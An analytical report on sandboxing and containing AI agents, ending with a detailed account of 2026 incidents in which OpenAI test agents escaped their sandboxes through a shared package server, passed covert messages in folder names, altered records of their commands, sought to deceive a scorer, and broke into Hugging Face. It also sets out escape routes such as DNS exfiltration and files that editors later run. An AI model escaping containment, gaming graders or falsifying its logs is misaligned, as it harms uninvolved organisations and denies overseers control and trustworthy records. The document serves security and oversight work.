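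Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, tested OpenClaw and three similar agents against 16 attacks. They gave each agent its own virtual machine, restored the machine to a clean state before every test, and recorded the agent's actions from the operating system's kernel instead of relying on the agent's replies. Where possible, they used the recommended default settings. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three trials.

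| Agent | Approach | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that failed | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Broad functions, no sandbox by default | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside NVIDIA's OpenShell | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| IronClaw | A rewrite with security as its main aim | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot | A very small code base, with its optional sandbox on | 7 | 8 | 1 |

The totals count serious and minor attacks equally, and IronClaw escaped some attacks only because it lacked the function they targeted, so the specific attacks NemoClaw stopped are more informative. OpenShell kept the agent from overwriting its own core software, reading secrets from its environment, collecting stored credentials, changing its configuration and fetching arbitrary web addresses. It did not protect one user's data from another user of the same agent, or one skill's data from another skill, because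 that access happens inside its boundary. It also didn't stop the agent from messaging people it had no reason to contact, because NemoClaw needs access to the messaging service.

Most of the tests used one open-weight model. Pirch and colleagues repeated the tests for IronClaw with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5, and most of the attacks still worked, some after rewording.

Airlock uses OpenShell as its supervisor. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, OpenShell refuses every outgoing connection unless a rule matches the destination, the port and the program making the request. Its proxy takes a digital fingerprint of each program the first time the program connects, and refuses the connection if someone later replaces the program. A program can't bypass the proxy by ignoring the proxy settings, because the sandbox's network leads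 only to the proxy. The file and process rules are fixed for the life of the sandbox, but an operator can change the network rules while it runs.

Some of OpenShell's defaults are looser than this suggests. Unless the operator specifies a protocol for a destination, the proxy checks where the connection goes but doesn't inspect its contents. When inspection is on, the proxy by default logs requests that break the rules but still forwards them. NVIDIA recommends starting this way to test the rules, then switching to blocking. If the host's kernel doesn't support the file restrictions, the sandbox by default starts without them and records a serious warning.

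NemoClaw's standard rules are narrower. NVIDIA's *Network Policies* lists five groups of destinations that the sandbox may reach, most with limits on the kind of request. One is ClawHub, a distribution site for OpenClaw skills, where the agent may post as well as download. The default configuration adds several package registries and, if the user selects it, a web search service. Each of these is a capability grant in Anthropic's sense, and someone who installs NemoClaw with the defaults accepts them all at once.

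### The products side by side

The last column in this table is an inference from the designs.

| Product | Isolation | Default network access | Who approves exceptions | What leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai code execution | gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | Anthropic controls it; its account of the design gives no default | Nobody; the boundary is fixed | Answers and files that the user takes away |
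| Claude Code, sandbox on | Operating-system sandbox | Off | The user, or a second model | Files written in the project folder |
| Claude Cowork | Virtual machine for the code; harness and local tool servers on the host | Listed domains | Administrators set the limits; the user chooses folders and connectors | Changes to the shared folder, and anything a local tool server does |
| Codex, local | Operating-system sandbox | Off | The user, or a reviewer agent | Files written in the project folder |
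| Codex, cloud | OpenAI's cloud | Full during setup, then off | The user, in the settings | Code that the user accepts without reading |
| OpenShell | Kernel restrictions, and a proxy for all traffic | Listed destinations | An operator outside the sandbox | Contents of permitted connections, unless the operator turns on inspection and blocking |
| OpenClaw | None by default | Open | Largely nobody; its own rules are rudimentary | Nearly everything |

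None of these products meets the standard for strong containment. Each releases free-form text or files that no checker could fully account for. Most also send the model everything the agent reads, and for the local products that data leaves the user's machine. They do better on mediation, at least for network traffic. With network access off, or with a proxy as the only route out, the agent's code can't reach an unlisted server, no matter how the agent justifies the request.

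### Human approval as a release gate

When an agent wants to cross the boundary, most of these products ask a person. The best public figures on how well this works come from Anthropic, which measured all of them itself on its own products:

- Users of Claude Code approved about 93% of permission prompts.
- The sandbox reduced the number of prompts by 84%.
- A second model that reviews commands in place of the user catches about 83% of overeager actions, and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands.

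The 93% approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 93% of requests if 93% of them were harmless. The share of harmful requests that users approve would be a better measure, but Anthropic doesn't report it. Anthropic does say that people pay less attention to each prompt as the number of prompts grows, and one would expect a high approval rate if they had stopped reading.

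If an agent tries 1,000 commands and 10 of them are overeager, a user who approves 93% of requests without reading them would let about 9 of the 10 through. At Anthropic's rates, the second model would let about 2 through and block about 4 of the 990 harmless commands. This makes the automated reviewer far better than an inattentive person, though it may be worse than an attentive one. It may also share blind spots with an agent built on a similar model, which is less of a problem with human reviewers.

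The sandbox helps by making most permission prompts unnecessary. A user who once saw 100 prompts would now see 16. These are probably the more consequential ones, because they concern actions that the sandbox would otherwise block. If she still approved 93% of them, she would let about 15 of these actions through.

A release gate checks a finished output and releases exactly what it checked, whereas a permission prompt usually shows the user a command that hasn't run yet. The command's effects can depend on files it loads and programs it starts, which the prompt doesn't display. The user also wants the task finished, so they are a less independent checker than OpenSAFELY's reviewers.

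Anthropic's usage data suggest that, as people gain experience, they drift from approving each step to monitoring the agent. Experienced users let the agent act without approval about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt it more often while it works. Monitoring is reasonable for edits that users can undo, but it comes too late for an email that has already been sent. Anthropic expects drift to become harder to notice as agents write more ambitious commands and users run several agents at once.

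More specific approval requests might help operators avoid granting too much access. In OpenShell, a blocked agent can draft the exception it wants, which a developer then approves or rejects from outside the sandbox. In an example from NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor*, the draft would let one program update files in the documentation folder of one repository. The developer grants only the access written in the rule, whatever reasons the agent gives for it. Without such a draft, the operator may end up approving the whole destination, and that approval lasts until someone deletes the sandbox. A second tool, the policy prover, checks whether a set of permissions stays within limits the operator has defined. If it doesn't, the tool produces a specific action that would exceed them.

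NVIDIA leaves the drafting feature off by default. When a developer rejects a request, the agent receives the developer's reasons, which help an honest agent narrow its request but would also help a dishonest one find wording that gets through.

### When the person asking has been misled

The phishing exercise at Anthropic is the clearest evidence for limits that apply whatever the user appears to intend. A researcher disguised a request as ordinary work, an employee passed it on to Claude, and in 24 of 25 runs Claude sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address.

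The model's training against injected instructions helped little because this instruction came from its own user. Asking for approval wouldn't have helped much either. Claude Code's sandbox blocks network connections by default, but the employee would have decided whether to allow an exception, and already believed the task was legitimate. A network or file rule would have stopped the theft regardless of what the employee believed, provided the company had set it and the employee couldn't lift it.

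Such rules also block people with good reasons. An employee who needs to send a file to a new supplier has to find an administrator first. This inconvenience arises because the rules apply regardless of intent, and a company can reduce it only by answering such requests quickly.

After the exercise, the researchers posted the working prompt in Anthropic's internal chat to discuss it. A colleague pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat, so the team added a distinctive marker to the discussion so that they would notice if an agent picked the text up.

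### Files that trusted software runs later

A coding agent must be able to write to the project folder, which in the local products is on the host. Other programs, such as code editors, also read this folder. An editor looks there for instructions on how to build, test and open the project, and some of those instructions can make it start a program. The editor runs outside the sandbox with the developer's full rights, so if the agent writes a file with such instructions, the editor may later do on the host what the agent couldn't do from inside the sandbox.

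*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), from the security company Pillar, reports seven ways for an agent to get past the sandbox boundary in four coding products: Cursor, Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent could get out without breaking the sandbox, by writing something that trusted software outside would later run, load or treat as safe. For years people had written project files and colleagues had reviewed them, so nobody designed the editors to expect files from an agent that an outsider might be influencing.

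The remaining weaknesses are closer to mistakes described in earlier sections. One product's sandbox allowed everything its designers hadn't thought to forbid. Another skipped approval for a command because the command's name suggested that it only reads files, although certain options let it do more. Three products let the agent contact a background service on the host that had far wider rights than the agent and would act on its behalf.

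Pillar lists five of the seven findings as fixed. Google accepted the two in Antigravity as valid but lowered their severity, reasoning that an attacker would first have to deceive the user or get them to trust a malicious repository. This is a modest obstacle, since coding agents are routinely used on other people's repositories. Pillar sells a product that monitors this handover between agent and host, so it has an interest in calling the problem widespread. The vendors' fixes are better evidence that the individual flaws were real.

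Claude Code had a related weakness. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of project files that could run code when a user opened the project, before Claude Code had asked whether the user trusted the folder. In each case, Anthropic changed Claude Code to read such files only after the user has agreed. Anthropic expects a slower version of the problem to grow as agents keep more notes, memories and settings between sessions, because an instruction planted in any of these loads again whenever the agent starts.

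A stronger sandbox doesn't close this gap, because the shared folder would still be on the host even if Cowork's virtual machine were flawless. Cohen and colleagues at Pillar recommend treating any file that can start a program as sensitive, asking for explicit approval when an agent creates or changes one, and running any program such a file starts under the same restrictions as the agent. They also recommend recording which files the agent wrote, so that other software can treat them differently.

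A release gate could apply the first two recommendations without involving the editor. The agent would work on its own copy of the repository, and the gate would pass ordinary source files back to the host but hold any file that can start a program, leaving the developer a handful of files to read closely. The ordinary source code would still be dangerous if she ran it without reading it, but she would have to decide to run it.

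### Security software that can't see inside

Companies often install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on their staff's computers to monitor programs and files for signs of an intrusion. When corporate security teams evaluated Claude Cowork, they asked Anthropic why their EDR software couldn't see what the agent was doing. Cowork contains the agent in a virtual machine, and the same isolation prevents the EDR software from inspecting the programs inside. From the host, Cowork looks like a single process running a virtual machine.

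Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring. A company whose rules require it to monitor every work computer may therefore be unable to approve the better-isolated product.

Installing the security software inside the virtual machine would let it monitor activity there again, but an agent that gained full control of the machine could switch the software off or feed it false information. The agent could also alter logs kept inside the machine. In tests by Pirch and colleagues, an attacker could tamper with the log files of three of the four agents. A log kept at the boundary is harder to alter, which is why Airlock's supervisor sends its log to a separate service. OpenShell's supervisor also logs the connections it permits and refuses. But a boundary log shows only what crossed the boundary. An investigator could learn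 that the agent contacted the mail server at 3:14, but not which program inside composed the message or what it had read beforehand.

### What outsiders can establish

Most of the facts above come from the products' makers. Independent studies can test those claims or measure how common each safeguard is, and the two here do somewhat different things.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting AI systems in use, based on documents from four vendors. For 15 of them, at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. The rating covers whether the technology exists, and Ansari assesses separately whether it would withstand an adversary. The high ratings hold only if the company deploying the system cooperates and its users have low to medium capabilities. No mechanism was adequate against a highly capable state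 that deploys the system itself. A second rater checked seven of the ratings and agreed exactly on five. The study doesn't show what share of deployed agents have documented containment, because it counts mechanisms and not products.

Documentation is a poor substitute for testing. OpenClaw publishes a formal threat model and makes basic security claims, yet it failed all 16 tests, and Pirch and colleagues found "blatant gaps" between its security plans and its code. For example, OpenClaw's security audit checked for one risky kind of instruction but missed it when the same code was laid out differently. The developers of IronClaw and NemoClaw take security much more seriously, but each product had a small mistake that let an attack through an otherwise effective sandbox.

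Pirch and colleagues also argue that a product should be secure as delivered, because ordinary users can't be expected to know what each setting does. By that standard, a survey would have to record defaults as well as features. For example, OpenShell can block requests that break its rules, but by default it only logs them.

### The case for weaker containment

Restricting an agent's access reduces risk but also limits what the agent can do. Of Anthropic's three designs, the claude.ai container exposes the user's computer to the least risk, but for the same reason it can't work in the user's folders or continue a project from one session to the next. NVIDIA describes OpenShell as a response to this tradeoff: agents are most useful when they can read files, install packages and use credentials, but that access also creates the risk.

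Giving agents more access can have large benefits. A year before it described its designs, Anthropic would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services. Such access is now routine, and the company says its developers are more productive as a result. It argues that as agents take on work that once needed a person or a team, restricting them means giving up more. Anthropic profits when customers accept this argument, but that doesn't determine whether the argument is sound.

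A team can decide whether to give an agent wider access by comparing the expected gain with the expected loss. Suppose wider access saves the team 200 hours a year and brings a 1% chance of an accident. If the accident would take 5,000 hours to repair, the expected loss is 50 hours and the access is worth having. If it would take 100,000 hours, the expected loss is 1,000 hours and the access is not worth having. Better models make an accident less likely, while containment limits the damage and so can make wide access acceptable where it otherwise wouldn't be. Anthropic reasoned this way in April 2026 when it held back its model Claude Mythos Preview because it judged the possible damage too great.

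The trade-off is harder to justify when different people gain and lose. The team saves hours of work, but if customer records leak, most of the harm may fall on the customers, who had no say in the agent's permissions.

Containment that is too strict can also lead users to turn it off. A developer who finds the Codex sandbox intolerable can run the agent with full access, which removes the file restrictions along with the network ones. A looser sandbox that she left on would contain the agent better. Containment can sometimes allow an agent more autonomy. Anthropic publishes a ready-made container for Claude Code that limits what the agent can reach, so that it can run unattended without asking about each action.

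It makes sense to give an agent more freedom where its mistakes are easy to reverse. The developer's repository keeps every earlier version of the settings file, so the agent could edit the file freely and she could undo a bad change in a few minutes, provided that nothing loads the file before she has looked at it. She could not undo the email to her colleague once the agent had sent it.

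## What the 2026 escapes showed about training and test environments

Developers also run agents that customers never use. While a company trains or tests a model, thousands of copies may run at once in separate sandboxes, and nobody approves each command. When the test measures hacking ability, the company also turns off safeguards that would block dangerous requests, to see what the model can do without them. The sandbox is then the main barrier left. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that should have been offline escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

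The fullest account of the failed boundary is OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers what the agents did and why. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, sent three people to OpenAI for six days in total. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and they did not assess the safeguards or how far the intrusion went. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) dates from 16 July, when the company didn't yet know whose agents had attacked it.

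### A sandbox with one service attached

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests hacking skill. Each agent gets a program with a particular weakness and has to exploit that weakness to retrieve a hidden string, the "flag", as proof. The agents worked in containers with a shell and other tools, and network controls outside the containers blocked direct connections to the internet.

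Agents often need to install software packages, so OpenAI gave them access to a package server, a product called Artifactory that it ran on its own network. The server fetched packages from public sites on the agents' behalf. OpenAI meant this to reduce direct contact with the outside. But the server had the internet connection that the agents lacked, so an agent that could get the server to make other requests could reach the internet too. Many sandboxes also shared the server and, until July, a single credential for it. (Some of OpenAI's other research work had a second opening, a centrally controlled web cache.)

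One agent's escape attempts on 9 July show how much containment depended on the package server. The agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound filter blocked the connection. The agent then got out through flaws in the package server, a route the filter did not cover.

### Warnings from May to July

The July escape followed two months of smaller ones, and OpenAI's staff noticed several of them.

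| Date | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, one left a note on the package server asking other agents for a missing file | No known response |
| 26 May | Used the server to reach the internet | Around this time, a team saw an agent posting messages and getting forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Gained administrator rights over the server | No known response that day |
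| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network | An alert fired; responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Crashed the server with heavy traffic | Staff found the administrator-level break-in, took the server offline and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed the hacking tests |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The failure to act seems more serious. By 27 June, responders had worked out that agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. Yet the leaders who handled the crash eight days later treated a containment failure as a break-in on one server. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they didn't know the message board existed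 or didn't grasp its importance.

In line with that diagnosis, they removed the shared credential, blocked the flaw that had given the agents administrator rights, and limited the requests agents could make. But the rebuilt server still connected the sandboxes to the internet, and the agents were online again just after midnight on 8 July.

Rebuilding the server erased the messages, but the model kept what it had learned. The internal research model behind most of the July activity had trained during the weeks when its copies had a message board and internet access. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs that had contributed to the model, it found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common as training went on, and that some had earned a reward. In one task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software library without seeing it found a way to reach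 the original and copy it, and the training process scored this as a success. A leaky sandbox is therefore worse in training than in a test, because training can teach the model to look for leaks, and later sandboxes then have to contain that model.

### Messages between isolated agents

Each agent had its own sandbox, and OpenAI intended the agents to have no contact with one another, but they could all use the package server. The agents that left notes there in May didn't need to exploit a flaw in the server, because the shared credential allowed them to leave files on it. After OpenAI withdrew the credential, agents wrote messages in folder names. According to METR, this took only the minimal permissions an agent needs to install packages. Lampson had described storage channels like this in 1973. Closing this one would have required a separate server for each agent, or a server on which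 agents couldn't leave anything behind.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They divided up the work, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own tasks so that others could learn from the results. Discoveries now remained available after the agents that made them had finished their runs. The sandbox therefore had to contain hundreds of agents with a shared memory, although OpenAI had planned for each one to work alone.

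Many of these agents had tasks that they probably couldn't complete. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among these 198. Agents soon found an easy way to calculate the flag without exploiting anything. But they had read that the scorer would also check *how* they obtained it, so they spent days looking for a way to deceive the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so even the successful parts of the attack could not have raised their scores.

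The agents' own scruples gave little protection. OpenAI quotes agents that called the attack unethical and left, and others that interfered with transfers of private data. But 533 agents were already active on the board when the attack began, and METR found that more than 90% of them quickly joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task.

Agents also altered some records of their actions. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, METR found that the command shown wasn't the one that had run. The cases it saw were small tests, but it warns that better disguised cases would be harder to find. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless those logs differ from the transcripts METR received. Anyone investigating an escape needs to know which records the agent could change,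 because those records are poor evidence of what it did.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents reasoned that Hugging Face might hold material about their test. On 10 July, one of them found 14 working user credentials that somebody had left in a public dataset. The next day, agents uploaded a dataset designed to exploit flaws in the software that Hugging Face uses to process datasets. The software first revealed secrets from Hugging Face's servers and later ran the agents' commands.

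Within 13 hours of gaining control of part of one server, the agents had administrator or host-level access in several clusters (groups of servers managed together). OpenAI reports they ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for databases, cloud accounts and the company's internal messaging system, and copied some private datasets. As of 16 July, Hugging Face had found no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models or software packages. OpenAI says none of its own customers' data was affected.

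The parties disagree about what the agents wanted, though the boundary should have held whatever their motive. In a later timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face treats the whole intrusion as an attempt to cheat on the test. OpenAI stresses the agents' search for solutions. METR thinks the agents cared more about learning how the scorer worked than about stealing answers.

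Hugging Face detected the attack using language models that sort through its security alerts. When its staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial models, the models refused because the logs were full of attack commands. The staff instead used an open-weight model on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

OpenAI learned of its part in the attack late, after Hugging Face had already noticed the intrusion. The agents had been online for more than eleven days before an alert started OpenAI's investigation. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored externally, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because it had seen the attacker use them, a detail Willison highlights in his timeline of the incident.

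### An alarm is not a brake

That alert fired at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with the package server. By then the agents had turned to OpenAI's own research systems, using a recent, publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel and a signing key left over from earlier activity. OpenAI's timeline gives the next few hours:

- At 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alarm.
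- At 15:59, they took control of a machine that hosted the package server.
- At 16:48, they created a new administrator account.
- At 17:34, an agent completed its assigned ExploitGym task in the intended way.
- At 17:37, responders began stopping the test.

Some of the worst damage to OpenAI's systems happened in the five and a half hours after the alert. Better detection might have triggered the alert earlier, but it wouldn't have shortened the delay that followed, and in June the staff had an alert and chose not to stop the run.

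OpenAI then expanded a monitor that reads the models' written reasoning and actions. OpenAI estimates that the expanded monitor would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The alarm would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and the estimate is probably optimistic because OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident.

OpenAI had a much earlier warning on 20 September, when an agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot from a sandbox that was supposed to have no internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* reports at least 20 queries, one of which asked for the capital of France. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and an employee acknowledged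 it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

In August, OpenAI had announced its 30-minute rule for severe alerts, so if this alert counted as severe, the staff were about two hours late. The July attack suggests how much agents can do in such a delay. Skybrian's repost in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. That averages about 163 an hour, or roughly 400 in two and a half hours, though many agents shared the work.

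OpenAI had also been working on a system that would end a test if the people it alerted failed to respond. It might not have helped in September, when a person responded within three minutes but the run continued. A safer system would pause the run as soon as a severe alert fires and require someone to approve restarting it. False alarms would then waste expensive computing time, which gives companies a reason to avoid this arrangement and may explain why automatic stops are little used before an emergency.

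American lawmakers have proposed making shutdown systems mandatory. One bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut down a dangerous system. Stan reports that experts doubt a single switch could work, because large models run in many data centres that a company may not fully control. That objection applies to a model with customers around the world. Stopping one training run on systems the company controls, as OpenAI was trying to do in September, should be much easier.

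### Three ways for a boundary to fail

People call all of these incidents escapes, but the boundaries failed for different reasons and need different repairs.

A misconfigured boundary works as configured, but its settings are wrong. While attacking Hugging Face, the agents also ran code in an account on Modal, a company that rents out computing power. Willison (2026) quotes Modal's chief technology officer as saying that a customer had published an entry point that let anyone on the internet run code in its sandboxes. Modal's isolation between customers held. The remedy is to correct the settings and test the boundary before each run by trying to get out from inside.

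Anthropic's cases also began with misconfigured tests. In July 2026 the company disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during such tests, the earliest in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. A model in a hacking test attacks whatever the test environment lets it reach, so a wrong network setting can lead to an illegal attack on an uninvolved organisation.

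An agent breaches a boundary by exploiting a flaw in it. The agents exploited flaws in Hugging Face's file-processing software and in OpenAI's package server, where they gained administrator rights. The owner of a boundary can repair a known flaw, but this doesn't protect against undiscovered ones. OpenAI's agents found several new flaws within weeks.

In the third kind of failure, an agent uses a permitted exit for another purpose. The first notes on the package server are an example, since the agents used a working credential for an action that the server allowed. The theft of files from Claude Cowork through an approved domain is another. Because there is no flaw to patch, designers have to remove the exit or restrict what can pass through it. CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, makes a related distinction between sandboxing, which determines whether an agent can reach a resource, and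 the separate rules that must determine what the agent may do there.

The September incident is harder to classify. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, says that the agent reached the chatbot through DNS lookups, which find the addresses of websites and can carry text out of a sandbox with no web access. The boundary was misconfigured if OpenAI meant to block these lookups, but if OpenAI meant to allow them, the agent used a permitted exit for another purpose.

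The Straits Times lists Google and Meta among the developers whose models have caused breaches in recent months, and Green mentions that Google coaxed its Gemini model into mild attacks on some websites.

### The incidents against the yardstick

The table applies the four tests of strong containment to OpenAI's incidents. The verdicts are inferences from the published accounts.

| Test | Hugging Face, 8–13 July | OpenAI's own cluster, 19 July | Chatbot, 20 September |
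|---|---|---|---|
| Every effect passes through a monitor | Failed: the package server relayed requests that the network filter would have refused | Failed: agents moved from the server's host to other machines | Failed: the queries went through a gap in the filter |
| The agent can't alter the monitor | Failed: agents forged administrator credentials for the server | Failed: agents administered the cluster and opened new network entry points | Unsettled: press accounts mention no tampering |
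| The monitor is small enough to verify | Almost certainly failed: it relied on a large general-purpose server | Almost certainly failed: it also relied on the Linux kernel and the cluster's software | Unsettled: press accounts don't describe the filter's design |
| The designers have accounted for all remaining outputs | Failed: folder names and outgoing requests could carry any text | Unsettled: OpenAI reports which secrets agents read, but not everything that left | Failed: at least 20 unchecked questions got out |

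The failures in July were connected. Once the agents had found a route around the network filter, the filter's quality no longer mattered, and the package server in effect became the monitor, though nobody had designed it for that job. Anthropic's misconfigured tests also failed to restrict access, since the agents could reach real targets that the designers had meant to exclude.

### What OpenAI changed

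OpenAI's first steps, in the days after 20 July, were to block ExploitGym, remove the package server from the research sandboxes and deny the sandboxes all outgoing connections. It also moved every research sandbox to a microVM. By 25 July it had stopped all use of the model behind most of the attack, and had stopped further training of that model and of models derived from it.

The lasting changes that OpenAI describes fit the July failures fairly well. Two separate layers of network controls, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster, must now both allow any connection by a high-risk agent. Agents doing high-risk work may not reach the internet even indirectly, except through a cached service that some tasks need. OpenAI is also isolating or replacing the services that sandboxes share, and wants to prevent a compromised machine from changing its own network limits. It plans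 to have its own models attack the boundary continuously, because engineers often open gaps by accident when they change something else.

Two layers of containment are much stronger than one only if they fail independently. If each misses 1% of escape attempts and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss about one attempt in 10,000. But if both rely on the same package server, an agent that controls the server may get past both every time. OpenAI's report stresses independence for this reason, but it doesn't show how independent the new layers are.

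OpenAI is also training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from unknown agents. It found that using the instructions and harness from its commercial products could make attacks on infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100 times rarer. These measures are worth having, but they work by changing what the agent tries to do, and a hacking test has to run safely even when they fail or the testers have switched them off.

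OpenAI had made some of these changes and was still working on others when the agent reached the chatbot in September. It then paused tool-use training for its most capable models until it had fixed the sandbox, and said it would not resume training the model involved. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety non-profit, said in the Bloomberg article carried by The Straits Times that the question was whether OpenAI would look for the root cause or apply a quick patch and carry on. The July repairs to the package server were a quick patch that kept the agents offline for only about two days.

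### Is a sandbox enough?

Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, used this question as the title of his essay on the incidents. He presents himself mainly as a judge of other people's arguments.

The first argument for sandboxing is that OpenAI's mistakes were avoidable. The company attached a large server with internet access to its sandboxes, gave many agents the same credential, and resumed the tests two days after finding an intruder in the server. Green adds that the company hadn't patched a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. Engineers have known for decades how to avoid all of these mistakes. ExploitGym doesn't need the internet, so OpenAI could have copied the packages onto each sandbox beforehand and left the machines with no outside connection. An agent can find a new flaw only in software it can reach, so every service the designers remove makes escape harder,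 however capable the agent is.

The first counterargument is that flaws remain. An agent always shares something with its host, and a tester whom Schneier quotes found that even harmless-looking features of an ordinary virtual machine, such as a display, gave a capable agent more to attack. OpenAI's agents got out of a virtual machine's inner sandbox and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used products. Designers have to close every route, because agents need only one and can try thousands of times. OpenAI left a gap in September even though an embarrassing earlier incident had given it strong reason to be careful.

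The case for sandboxing seems stronger for a hacking test with a fixed list of programs. A physically separate network would remove the routes that the agents used in July and September, and the drawback would mostly be inconvenience. The agents might still take over their own machines, but they could not reach systems outside the network. An agent training for office work is harder to isolate, because it has to practise with websites, email and other people's files. Simulated versions can replace some of these, though perhaps not well enough to prepare the agent for the real ones.

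The case for relying on a sandbox is much weaker after release, because a customer's agent is useful only if it has live connections. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), points out that OpenAI's separately isolated agents left instructions for each other in a shared package cache, and that those instructions changed what the recipients did. He asks readers to imagine the same thing happening between different people's personal assistants, through email or shared documents. A message could then persuade one assistant to pass it on to the next, which is how a computer worm spreads. Green knows of no such worm outside a laboratory, but he cites evidence from OpenAI that its models will pass on self-replicating instructions.

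A worm like this could spread without breaking any sandbox. Each assistant would receive the message through an account it is supposed to read and forward it through a mail server it is allowed to use. To stop the worm, somebody would have to check what the assistants send each other or keep a stranger's text from controlling what they do.
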